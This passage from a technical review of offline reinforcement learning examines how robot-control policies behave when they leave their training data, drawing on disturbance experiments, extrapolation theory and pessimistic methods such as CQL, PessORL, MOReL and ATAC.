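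Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that as almost any input to a ReLU classifier is scaled up, the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. The only condition is that no two outputs have identical slopes in the outermost regions. These classifiers have the same form as a Q-network with one output per action. Dividing all the outputs by a constant before the softmax only means that the input must be scaled up further to get the same effect, and a rule that rejects low-confidence answers will miss these cases because the confidence is high. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. A robot's joint angles can't, so we can't use the theorem to predict how sharp the probabilities will be at a lean of 50 degrees.

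In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested whether a policy's action choices are more random (higher in entropy) in unfamiliar states. They trained each policy by ordinary trial and error on four levels of a simple platform game, then used its entropy to tell those levels from new ones. Their score was the chance that a random state from a new level has higher entropy than a random state from a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The eight policies that mastered their levels scored from 0.52 to 0.76, which Sedlmeier and colleagues call unreliable. Snapshots taken after the first training update, when the policies could barely play, scored higher, at 0.71 to 0.78. Training probably made the policies' action choices less random on new levels as well as familiar ones.

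A *confident failure* is a harmful action that a policy takes in an unfamiliar state with no sign of trouble in its output. "Confident" describes the output, not an inner state. All of a deterministic policy's failures in unfamiliar states are confident failures, because its output includes no measure of uncertainty. The output of a policy with a spread or a softmax could in principle indicate trouble, but training doesn't ensure that it will. The robot's operator needs a separate signal, such as the disagreement among several networks.

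### Drift towards a constant answer

The best evidence on the other side comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs such as images and text become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards one fixed value. This value tends to be close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best answer a network could give without looking at the input:

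$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i).$$

Here *y*ᵢ are the correct answers in the training data and ℒ is the training loss. With squared error, the best constant is the average answer. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class. For a network that outputs a Gaussian, it is the overall mean with a wide spread.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews, with three different losses, five times each. They then tested the networks on altered or unusual inputs, such as sketches of objects that the training data showed only in photographs. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data and recording the classifier's confidence, from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1. The outputs generally came closer to the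 constant as this score rose. In the Gaussian case the predicted spread widened, so an untrained spread can sometimes move in the useful direction.

They traced the drift to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds a constant, called a bias. The weights of a trained network respond mainly to a few patterns that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. They found that the accumulated biases are close to the best constant answer.

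Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to this drift. Images that they had altered to fool a digit classifier strengthened the internal signal and pushed the outputs away from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, the outputs drifted as expected when they blurred the photographs, but the estimated ages rose when they added speckles, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. A shove that tips the robot's torso could be more like the speckles than the blur, since it gives an extreme value to a number that the policy already relies on.

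Rocha and colleagues say that networks typically extend their last slope forever when they have few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and typically drift to a constant when they have very many inputs, as with images. The walker's Q-network takes 17 state numbers and six torques as inputs, so it looks more like the first kind. A policy that works from camera images might drift to a constant. Nobody has settled which behaviour offline policies show, and Kang and colleagues leave imitation and Q-learning to future work.

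A policy whose output drifts to a constant is not necessarily cautious. If a policy imitates a log of a robot walking, the constant that minimizes squared error is the average torque over the whole gait. That average combines the torques for pushing off with each leg and swinging it forward, and a robot that applied it in mid-stride would probably fall. Rocha and colleagues suggest that a plausible constant may even be more dangerous than a wildly growing output, because it arouses less suspicion.

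Kang and colleagues show when the drift does produce caution. Their program sees a picture from one of ten classes and can name a class or abstain. A correct class earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and abstaining earns 0. One version predicts the reward of each option and takes the highest. Without looking at the picture, naming any given class is worth

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5,$$

so the best constant answer favours abstaining. As the pictures became noisier, this version abstained more and more often. The other version was a standard classifier trained to output the correct class. Abstaining is never the correct class in its training data, so its best constant answer never includes abstaining, and it almost never abstained. Across four datasets the two versions earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward predictor did increasingly better as the pictures became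 less familiar.

The digit experiment by Mohammedalamen and colleagues seems to contradict this. Asking for help was the best constant answer there too, because it earned 0.25 while naming a digit earned only 0.1 on average, yet the program that chose the answer with the highest predicted reward hardly ever asked. The difference in rewards between the two tasks probably explains this. If *p* is the program's implied probability for the most likely class, naming that class in the task with penalties is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, so the program abstains whenever *p* is below 0.8. In the digit task, it asks for help only when *p* is below 0.25. A partial drift is enough to bring *p* below 0.8 but not below 0.25.

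The drift toward the best constant answer therefore produces caution only if a cautious option exists, the best constant answer selects it, and mistakes are penalized heavily enough that a partial drift also leads the policy to select it. A designer can also build a default answer into the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a classifier and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class outweighs all the original ones far enough from the data.

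### How one mistake can cost the rest of a run

A single bad torque lasts 0.008 seconds, but it can do lasting damage because it may move the robot into a posture where the next torque is also a guess.

Levine and colleagues present a classic result about this for an unusually favourable case. The log gives the correct action for every state it contains, and the policy only has to imitate it. In states like those in the log, the policy errs with probability ε. A run lasts *H* steps. Suppose, pessimistically, that the first mistake takes the policy outside the log and that every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *H* − *t* + 1 wrong actions. Its probability is at most ε, so

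$$\text{expected wrong actions}\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

The policy's total error grows as ε*H*². If the policy could learn the correct actions in the states it visits itself, its error rate would also be ε there, and its total error would be only ε*H*.

With ε = 0.01 and *H* = 100, ε*H* is one wrong action per run. The sum above gives 50.5, and ε*H*² gives 100, which is every step of the run. Both overstate even the worst case, because they ignore that a run can have only one first mistake. The exact worst-case figure is about 37 wrong actions. The chance of at least one mistake in the run is 63%, and a typical first mistake leaves many steps to go. The walker's full run has 1,000 steps, and at the same error rate about 901 of them would be wrong.

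Real systems often do better than the quadratic bound because they recover from mistakes. A walking robot that misplaces a foot may regain its usual gait within a few steps. If each excursion lasts five steps on average, the expected loss over 100 steps is at most about 5 wrong actions, and this loss again grows in proportion to *H*. Many mistakes also never take the robot outside the log, and some extrapolated actions are good. The quadratic bound is realistic mainly where errors are hard to undo, as when the robot falls and the run ends.

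In another respect, the calculation underestimates the loss, because it counts only departures that the policy causes. If a shove knocks the robot out of its familiar postures with probability 0.01 per step, and it never recovers, the expected loss is again about 37 steps in 100, even if the policy never makes a mistake in a familiar state. Levine and colleagues offer the theorem as a warning, noting that it concerns imitation rather than offline reinforcement learning itself. A typical offline log doesn't mark the correct actions.

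Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured something close to the two error rates. They trained policies with IQL on six simulated tasks, including mazes and a robotic hand, and then let them continue learning from their own attempts. Throughout, they compared the policies' actions with an expert's in the logged states, in held-out states from the same source, and in the states the policies themselves visited. In many of the tasks, the further training reduced only the error in the visited states. That error was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as well as they can within the logged data, and that performance often depends on how the methods affect the policy's actions in new states, which very few methods control.

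They also found that the learned Q-values remain useful in the states a policy meets during a run. Without any retraining, they shifted each action slightly in the direction that raised its Q-value:

$$a\leftarrow a+\beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

where β sets the size of the shift. This improved performance on many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin, so the extrapolated values were informative about which way to adjust the action. But the policies had reached these states on their own, without a shove, and many of the states were probably close to the log. When Park and colleagues could choose the data, they generally got better results from logs in which an expert acted with added noise. The noise made the logged actions worse but covered more of the states that a policy might later reach.

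## Measured failures when policies leave their data

Standard benchmarks rarely expose how policies fail outside their training data. Runs start from familiar postures and nobody disturbs the robot, so a policy reaches unfamiliar states mainly through its own errors. The published score is also an average over whole runs. Researchers who checked where the policies went, or who disturbed the robots, found failures that were not visible in the ordinary scores.

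### Drifting out of the data without a push

Mao and colleagues trained CQL and TD3+BC on a log of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. Half of the log came from an expert controller and half from a mediocre one. They ran each trained policy for 50,000 steps and compared the states it visited with 50,000 drawn at random from the log. They plotted the states with t-SNE, which maps long lists of numbers to two dimensions and is designed to keep similar states close together. To judge how bad each state was, they trained another controller by trial and error until it stopped improving, and used its estimate of the future reward from that state.

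Both offline policies reached states outside the logged data that had extremely low estimated values. If the estimates are right, even a very good controller could earn little from those states, so most of the loss was already unavoidable. But a neural network produced the estimates, and it may have been extrapolating to postures that a competent runner rarely gets into.

The map doesn't show how often the policies strayed or how much this hurt their performance. In the same paper's benchmark results for this log, TD3+BC scored 90.7 and CQL 75.6, on the usual scale where an expert scores 100. Mao and colleagues' method, which stayed almost entirely within the logged states, scored only one point more than TD3+BC. So TD3+BC probably left those states only rarely or briefly. This would fit Fujimoto and Gu's finding that offline policies with good averages have occasional very bad episodes.

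Park and colleagues measured errors in the policy's actions directly. Their finding that further training mainly reduces errors in the states a policy itself visits depends on the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p^{\pi}}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big],$$

where *p*^π is the distribution of states that the policy π visits and π\* is an expert policy. They tracked it over eight training runs per task.

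The measure has some weaknesses. An action that differs from the expert's may be just as good, and Park and colleagues call their error measures proxies. The states also change as the policy improves, so the error can fall because the policy acts better in unfamiliar states or because it stops reaching them, and the average doesn't show which. The expert may also have little experience of the states that a poor policy reaches.

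Still, the result has been influential. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the whole field, cites it when calling generalisation to unseen states the main bottleneck for current offline methods. This citation does not independently confirm the result, since it relies on the same evidence.

### Knocking the robot off course

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) report the clearest numbers in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained CQL on half-expert, half-mediocre logs of three simulated robots. During testing, they simulated an outside force by making the robot take 5, 10 or 20 random actions, then had the policy continue from the resulting posture. The table gives CQL's average scores over four training runs and the percentage fall from the undisturbed score.

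| Robot | Undisturbed | 5 random actions | 10 random actions | 20 random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 62.4 | 56.2 (−9.9%) | 52.9 (−15.2%) | 42.1 (−32.5%) |
| Walker | 98.7 | 81.1 (−17.8%) | 77.4 (−21.6%) | 52.0 (−47.3%) |
| Hopper | 111.0 | 110.4 (−0.5%) | 97.3 (−12.3%) | 54.4 (−51.0%) |

The paper also reports a 47.3% drop for the walker at the weakest level, but this must be an error. It is the same figure given for the strongest level, and a drop from 98.7 to 81.1 is only about 18%.

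The hopper lost 0.6 points after five random actions, 13.7 after ten and 56.6, half its score, after twenty. Small departures can therefore be harmless, but the damage can grow quickly as a robot moves further from the data.

These disturbances were also gentler than a knock. Jiang and colleagues give the random actions a magnitude of 0.001, on a scale where full torque is 1. If these actions replaced the policy's own, the motors were practically switched off, for at most 0.16 seconds in the walker's case. If they were only added to the policy's actions, they were probably too small to explain such large losses. Replacement therefore seems more likely, which would make the test a brief loss of power in mid-stride rather than an outside push.

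Most of the situations the robots faced after the strongest disturbance must have been recoverable, because policies that Jiang and colleagues trained to return to familiar states lost only 3% to 6% in the same test. CQL's losses came from what the policy did after the disturbance. Maps of the visited states, like those of Mao and colleagues, showed CQL drifting away from the data, and one sequence of images shows a CQL walker that is knocked and then fails to recover.

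The same weakness appeared in RORL, a later method that smooths its estimates around the logged states to make them more robust. Jiang and colleagues report that it performed well after five random actions but lost 45% to 59% of its score after twenty, depending on the robot, so its protection evidently did not extend far from the data.

Mao and colleagues ran a rougher version of the test, adding random noise of magnitude 0.5 to the policy's actions for varying numbers of steps. They repeated the experiment with five training runs. CQL and TD3+BC again lost more performance than a policy trained to correct its state.

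Both papers used CQL as a baseline for a new method, so its exact losses deserve some scepticism. Even without disturbance, CQL scored 62.4 on the half-cheetah log in one paper and 75.6 in the other, a larger difference than ten random actions made. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because CQL's scores fell for all three robots and fell further as the disturbance grew.

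### Starting in an unfamiliar state

Jiang and colleagues also started runs with the robots directly in unfamiliar states. They trained a generator to produce states that could pass for logged ones but made the behaviour policy's choice of action as uncertain as possible. They recorded the score and how often the robot recovered.

CQL recovered in only 33.8% of runs with the half-cheetah, 39.1% with the hopper and 12.6% with the walker, scoring 20.4, 36.5 and 13.1 respectively. Recovery may have been impossible from some of these starting states. Even the policy trained to recover did so in only about a third of the walker's runs, and Jiang and colleagues show another case, after 100 random actions, in which it also failed. They explain that the log contains too little information to infer a way back from a state that far away. Without results for an expert trained by trial and error, we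 cannot tell how many of CQL's failures were avoidable.

The recovery rate is a better guide to caution than the score. A walker that caught its balance and then stood still would earn a point per step for staying upright but nothing for speed, so it would score far below an expert despite acting cautiously. A policy that flailed its legs and fell would also score poorly. But the recovery rate doesn't fully separate cautious from reckless behavior either, because a robot that lowered itself gently to the ground would presumably count as a failure. To measure caution directly, an experiment would have to record how hard the robot fell or how large its torques were after the disturbance, and none of these experiments reports either measurement.

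### New levels and new instructions

The robots above stay in the environment that produced their logs, but *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tests policies in new ones. It uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. Each game has the same aim on every level, but the layout and appearance vary. Each policy learned from a million steps of expert play on 200 levels, then played 100 new levels.

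Mediratta and colleagues compared BCQ, CQL and IQL with plain imitation, which copies the logged actions and learns no values. Imitation did better overall, both on the levels in the training data and on new ones. It also did better on new levels when half the data came from a controller about half as good as the expert. This is surprising because conservative methods are supposed to do better than imitation on mixed data. The conservative methods matched or beat imitation on most games when they were trained and tested on the same single level. Tests in one fixed environment had therefore given too favourable a picture of these methods.

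The results vary widely from game to game. These are the average rewards after training on expert play:

| Game | CQL, training levels | CQL, new levels | Imitation, training levels | Imitation, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 6.98 | 2.21 | 12.36 | 7.85 |
| Heist | 3.74 | 0.44 | 7.78 | 2.42 |
| Maze | 7.34 | 3.04 | 9.00 | 4.46 |
| Bossfight | 8.57 | 8.13 | 7.16 | 5.87 |
| Chaser | 3.94 | 4.39 | 5.60 | 4.62 |

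New levels do not always pose an unfamiliar problem for the policy. CQL lost nearly 90% of its reward on new levels in Heist, but in Bossfight it lost about 5% and clearly outperformed imitation. In Chaser it did slightly better on the new levels.

The experiment also doesn't show that conservative training makes policies generalise worse. The conservative methods often already did worse on the training levels, and with the mixed data the average gap between training and new levels was similar for all the methods. Mediratta and colleagues say that the policies tended to underfit, meaning they had not fully learned even the levels in the log. Much of the difference on new levels may therefore come from the difficulty of learning values from 200 different levels at once.

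Spreading a fixed dataset of one million steps over more levels, up to 100,000, considerably improved performance on new levels. Collecting ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels made little difference. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that broad coverage of states can help more than expert-quality actions.

A later paper, *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), describes a method that learns a model of the game from the log and trains its policy on playthroughs simulated with that model. On held-out levels of seven Procgen games, it consistently outperformed the standard offline algorithms, though with only three training runs per game. This suggests that the logs contain more useful information than the standard methods extract.

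Mediratta and colleagues' other test bed, WebShop, comes closest to measuring whether a policy holds back. It simulates an online shop with more than a million products, in which the policy reads an instruction, such as to buy a blue electric foot grinder under 50 dollars, then searches the site and buys something. A partly correct purchase earns part of the reward, but only a fully correct one counts as a success. On instructions from the training data, BCQ had a slightly higher success rate than imitation but a lower average score. Mediratta and colleagues interpret this to mean that BCQ bought only when it had high confidence in a product, while the imitation policy also bought at lower confidence and collected partial rewards.

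If BCQ was selective, this did not carry over to new instructions, where imitation had both the higher success rate and the higher score. But the experiment doesn't establish that BCQ was selective, because the averages don't show how often each policy declined to buy or what it was unsure about.

### Whether more pessimism would help

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the effect of increasing the weight on CQL's penalty, which is one way to make a policy more conservative. A moderately stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the logged actions. A penalty that is too strong can lower the Q-values broadly and shrink the differences between them, which are the policy's only basis for choosing actions. The weight that keeps the policy closest to the data is not necessarily the one that performs best, so a developer who tunes CQL for its benchmark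 score may end up with a policy that strays further from the data than it needs to.

Park and colleagues found a similar drawback to conservatism when they compared two ways of turning the same Q-values into a policy. The more conservative one, the weighted imitation that IQL uses, always keeps actions within the range spanned by the logged ones. The other resembles the TD3+BC objective and lets the policy go somewhat beyond that range where the Q-values are higher. It did as well or better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. On a walking-robot task with a log of exploratory behaviour, it scored 191 and weighted imitation scored 99, both using values learned with IQL.

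*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount. It tests this on a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow that must bring its hand to a target. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the target, and the best torques stay the same when the whole scene is rotated.

Networks were first trained to reproduce chosen Q-values at four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart. The values were made pessimistic by subtracting a constant from the value of every action except the best one. When the same constant was used at all four positions, more pessimism improved the score at new angles, where 1 is about perfect. The score rose from 0.76 with a constant of 0.01 to 0.99 with a constant of 10, which is about ten times the largest possible reward. A larger constant also widens the gap between the best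 action and the rest, so a small error at a new angle is less likely to change which action ranks highest.

In a second version, the values of two poor actions varied between positions, but the best action still ranked first everywhere. With pessimism of size 1, the policy remained perfect at the trained positions but scored 0.68 at new angles. Weltevrede and colleagues also prove, for idealised networks and certain environments, that mildly pessimistic values can generalise worse than extremely pessimistic ones if the mild pessimism is uneven in this way.

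In real offline learning, nobody sets the Q-values by hand, so the unevenness comes from the logged data. Weltevrede and colleagues trained CQL on ten runs recorded at a single shoulder position, using expert, mixed or poor data. CQL scored a perfect 1.0 at that position with all three datasets, so testing only there would have missed the drop at random rotations, where it averaged 0.54 with expert data, 0.36 with mixed data and 0.30 with poor data. IQL's averages there were similar.

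Weltevrede and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a training term that pushes the network to give the same output for a state and its rotated copies. CQL's scores at new rotations rose to 0.96, 0.78 and 0.60. The method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, which they acknowledge may limit its use. It would be hard to apply to a walker that has been knocked off balance, because gravity still points down and a leaning robot needs different torques from an upright one.

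## Making unfamiliar states look bad during training

CQL's penalty moves value from unfamiliar actions to logged ones within each logged state, so it never marks a whole state as bad. Several later methods instead lower the estimated value of unfamiliar states so that the policy will avoid them.

### Penalising states as well as actions

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, built a method called PessORL by adding one term to CQL's loss:

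$$\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\phi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here *d*^φ is a distribution that favours unfamiliar states, and ε sets the weight of the term. During training, the term lowers the values of states drawn from *d*^φ and raises those of logged states.

The method needs examples of unfamiliar states, which by definition are not in the log. For the simulated robots, Li, Tang and colleagues sample states from a range extending ten standard deviations either side of the average. They also train five networks to predict the next state. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are sparse, so the size of the difference, *u*(*s*), serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Each sampled state gets a weight proportional to *u*(*s*) × e^V(*s*), where V(*s*) is its current estimated value. The exponential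 usually dominates, since a state valued 10 points higher gets about 22,000 times the weight if *u*(*s*) is the same. Training therefore mainly lowers the values of unfamiliar states that have high estimates.

These samples probably don't closely resemble the postures a robot would actually reach. If the draws are uniform, the chance that all 17 numbers describing the walker's state fall within two standard deviations of their averages is about one in a trillion. Nearly every sample would be a mix of extreme angles and speeds, unlike an ordinary stumble.

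Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sample much closer to the log. Their method, CSVE, starts from a logged state, applies the current policy's action, and uses a learned model to predict the next state. It then penalises the values of these predicted states. In the idealised version, each round of training sets a state's value to

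$$\hat V_{k+1}(s)=y_k(s)-\alpha\left[\frac{d(s)}{d_u(s)}-1\right],$$

where *y*ₖ(*s*) is the usual target, *d*(*s*) is the state's share of the predicted states and *d*ᵤ(*s*) is its share of the log. A state that makes up 3% of the predictions and 1% of the log loses 2α. One that makes up 1% of the predictions and 2% of the log gains 0.5α.

Chen and colleagues compare the result to a soft "river" of low values around the dataset. The river is only one step wide, so a hard shove could carry the robot over it to postures whose values training never lowered.

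### What the proofs and benchmarks support

In the abstract of the PessORL paper, Li, Tang and colleagues say that their value estimate is below the true value "anywhere within the state space". Their proof assumes exact knowledge of the environment's rewards and transitions. When they allow for errors in estimating these from a finite log, the bound holds only for states and actions in the log. They explain that no bound is possible elsewhere, because the log contains no rewards or transitions from there.

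CSVE's bound is weaker in that it covers only the average value over the sampled states, so individual estimates can still be too high. It also requires every sampled state to appear in the log, because the formula above divides by zero for a state that doesn't. PessORL's derivation divides by the same quantity, so in both proofs an "unfamiliar" state can only be one that appears in the log, but rarely.

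On standard benchmarks, PessORL scored higher than CQL on 15 of 16 locomotion logs, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. On the mediocre hopper log, PessORL scored 76.4 and CQL scored 63.0. In tests on two logs, a version whose sampling ignored the networks' disagreement did worse than plain CQL, as did a version that subtracted the disagreement from the Q-values.

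CSVE averaged 74.8 over 15 locomotion logs, compared with 67.4 for CQL. It's less clear how much of this advantage comes from penalising states. Chen and colleagues also report results for AWAC, which they describe as their method without the state penalty. AWAC averaged 65.8, but more than half of its deficit relative to CSVE comes from one log, where AWAC scored 20.0 and CSVE scored 93.8. AWAC did slightly better than CSVE on the mediocre hopper and walker logs.

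Like other standard benchmark scores, these hardly test what a policy does outside the log.

### Simulated worlds with a dead end

A low value for an unfamiliar state can steer the policy away from that state only if the value of some earlier action depends on that low value. This dependence is weak in PessORL because the target for a logged action uses the next state in the log, so the value of a state missing from the log never enters a target. That value can affect the policy's choices only through the network's shared weights.

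A learned model can simulate a step from a logged state to one outside the log. CSVE uses its model this way to train the policy, shifting the policy's actions at logged states towards those whose predicted next states have higher values. Other methods train the policy on long stretches of simulated experience. The policy may then learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by using a torque that makes the simulated robot fly forward but would make a real one fall.

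MOPO, an early method of this kind, turns the model's estimated error into a penalty on the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

If a step would earn 3 points, the estimated error *u* is 0.5 and λ is 4, the simulated robot earns 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 point. The policy can still pass through uncertain states if the reward it can reach through them is high enough.

MOReL makes the boundary sharp. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, the method trains several models and measures the largest disagreement between any two of them about the next state. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, MOReL classifies the combination of state and action as unknown. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the resulting rules for the simulated world. Any unknown combination leads to an artificial state called HALT, which has a reward of −κ and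 which the simulated robot can never leave. The total value of ending up there is

$$-\kappa\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=-\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

or −100 if κ is 1 and γ is 0.99.

Suppose a slow gait earns 3 points per step and always stays in known states, while a fast gait earns 4 but has a 1% chance at each step of entering HALT. Without HALT, the fast gait would be worth 400 and the slow one 300. HALT lowers the fast gait's value to about 151, so the policy learns to walk slowly, and in this sense MOReL produces caution.

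The reward in HALT does not have to be negative. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method in which the simulated run ends with no further reward. The fast gait would then be worth about 201, still less than the slow one. But ending the run deters the policy only if it could expect positive total reward from continuing. If every step had a reward of −1, the policy would learn to seek unfamiliar states to end the run.

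HALT exists only in the simulated world used for training. When a real walker enters an unknown posture, the run does not end, and the finished policy keeps setting torques. An engineer could keep the disagreement test and connect it to a real emergency stop, but that would be a separate system that MOReL's training does not supply.

### Before and after the robot leaves the data

State penalties influence the policy's decisions before it reaches an unfamiliar state, but give almost no help once it is there. CSVE lowers the value of the whole state, so the highest-valued action in that state stays the same. In MOReL's simulated world, every action taken in HALT has the same result, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer one over another.

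PessORL is a partial exception, because it weights each action's value by the probability that the policy takes it. If three actions in an unfamiliar state have values of 2, 1 and 4, and the policy always takes the best one, the penalty lowers only the 4. A strong enough penalty will drop that action to second place. But the log contains no evidence about what any of the three would do, so the policy is as likely to give up a good action as a bad one. For robots with continuous torques, lowering the value has no direct effect on the policy, because PessORL trains the policy network only at logged states.

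MOReL trains the policy on a wider range of states than the log contains. It treats a combination of state and action as known if its models' predictions agree, which can happen even for postures that never occur in the log. *MOReL* (2020), the paper that introduced the method, presents this as an advantage because the policy can improve in states that are missing from the log but that the models can predict. In a posture with one known action and two unknown ones, the policy will learn to take the known one. Outside this wider range of states, the policy is still extrapolating.

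One of PessORL's tests suggests that some recovery is possible anyway. Li, Tang and colleagues trained policies to navigate two mazes, using about 1,000 expert runs with the same start and goal. They started the policies at random points, many of them far from the experts' route. PessORL earned more reward than CQL, BEAR and imitation in both mazes. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the value estimates, which are low in unfamiliar areas and rise towards the data, so that the agent is "attracted" back.

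The result is encouraging, but it comes from only three training runs per maze, and the reported returns don't separate starts near the route from starts far away. Mistakes are also less serious in a maze, because a wrong turn wastes time but can be reversed. Since the log contains no transitions from the unfamiliar areas, the network must have extrapolated a useful ranking of actions from the edge of the data. That may be much easier for positions on a map than for the posture of a falling robot.

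### Staying upright with the wrong reward

In states the data covers, pessimism can produce behaviour that most people would call cautious. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training policies on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The reversed rewards penalise a robot for moving forward and for staying upright.

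The table shows how many steps the robots lasted, out of a possible 1,000, after training on logs from mediocre controllers. ATAC, a strongly pessimistic method, trains the policy against the least favourable value estimates that still fit the log. Each figure is an average over ten training runs with 50 test episodes each.

| Robot and method | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed | True reward, falls deleted |
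|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATAC | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 | 840 |
| Hopper, CQL | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 | 504 |
| Walker, ATAC | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Walker, CQL | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 | 130 |

The controllers that produced these logs lasted 457 steps on average with the hopper and 840 with the walker. ATAC almost never fell with any of the wrong rewards, and its hopper lasted longer with them than with the true reward. It also moved well, as the hopper scored 94.0 with all rewards set to zero, compared with 84.8 with the true reward.

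A log from a randomly initialised hopper controller gave a more extreme result. That controller fell after 22 steps on average, but ATAC trained on its log with reversed rewards lasted 959 steps. Its score of 30.5 is equivalent to roughly one point per step, which is what the hopper earns for staying upright without moving forward. The policy had probably learned the cautious behaviour of standing nearly still.

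The explanation is how the logs end. The simulator stops a run when the robot falls, and for the experiments with wrong rewards, Li, Misra and colleagues also deleted the final step, which contains the fall. The remaining log has no fallen robots, so a robot that is about to fall is also about to leave the data. A pessimistic method treats leaving the data as the worst possible outcome. Suppose every logged step has a reward of 0, leaving the data is worth −100, and γ is 0.99. Then leaving after 10 steps is worth about −90, leaving after 500 steps is worth about −0.7, and never leaving is worth 0. The best policy therefore keeps the robot upright, even though none of the rewards in the log penalizes falling.

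Li, Misra and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the data a survival instinct. It comes only from the value estimates, and it favours whatever the log contains. They deleted the falls from the log because a run can remain in a fallen state forever, so a policy trained with the falls included could stay within the data by falling over.

CQL mostly failed this test. Its walker lasted 105 steps when trained with zero rewards. But the wrong rewards may not be the main cause, because it lasted only 130 steps when trained with the *true* rewards and the falls removed from the log. Li, Misra and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without the end-of-run signals. CQL's usual success with the walker depends on log entries that show where runs ended.

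The effect also disappears when the data do not favour good behaviour. The half-cheetah's runs never end early, so a policy survives however badly it runs. On a log that mixed expert and mediocre runs, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones. Even the policies trained on wrong rewards had guidance from the true reward, because for each log and each reward the experimenters tested up to four strengths of pessimism in the simulator and kept the one with the best true score.

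They also deleted every step that broke a safety rule from 16 logs in a safety benchmark, then trained ATAC on the rest without safety labels. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine of the 16 tasks, while the best specialised method for each task, which did use the labels, stayed within it on seven. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, however, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of 2.8 to 6, so deleting unsafe steps from a log does not always keep the policy away from them.

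### What the survival theorem guarantees

Li, Misra and colleagues also prove a theorem about this. If its conditions hold, the trained policy satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\big(\text{the run has left the dataset support by step } t\big)\le\iota,$$

where ι shrinks as the log grows and the method becomes more pessimistic. The proof covers ATAC, MOPO, MOReL and several other methods, but not CQL or IQL.

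Discounting makes the bound stricter about early steps than late ones. With γ at 0.99, a bound of 0.01 permits 1% of runs to leave the data at the first step, or every run to leave at step 459, which is less than halfway through the walker's full run.

The theorem requires the rewards in the log to lie between −1 and 1. The method must be pessimistic enough that no reward inside the data could make leaving the data worthwhile, and a policy that strays from it very slightly must not be able to earn much more than one that never strays. Only the theorem's second guarantee, which concerns performance, requires that staying in the data go together with earning a high true reward. The analysis ignores the practical difficulty of finding a policy that survives.

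For unfamiliar states, the theorem's most important condition is that some policy can indefinitely stay within what the data covers, from the usual starting states and under the environment's own randomness. If that randomness includes shoves that knock the robot into postures missing from the data, no such policy exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem also doesn't constrain what the policy does after it leaves the data. The proof adds a penalty for every step spent outside, so returning quickly would be better than staying out, but the log contains no transitions from outside, so the learner can't identify which actions lead back. A policy that hardly ever leaves on its own can also satisfy the bound regardless of what it would do outside, because those actions contribute almost nothing to the total.

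This is compatible with the disturbance tests, in which CQL's hopper lost half its score after 20 nearly powerless steps. A policy can be very good at staying in states the data covers and still have no useful response when something pushes it out of them. Li, Misra and colleagues did not disturb their robots, so their experiments do not show whether an ATAC policy that can stand for 1,000 steps would also recover better from a shove.

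## Training a policy to return to familiar states

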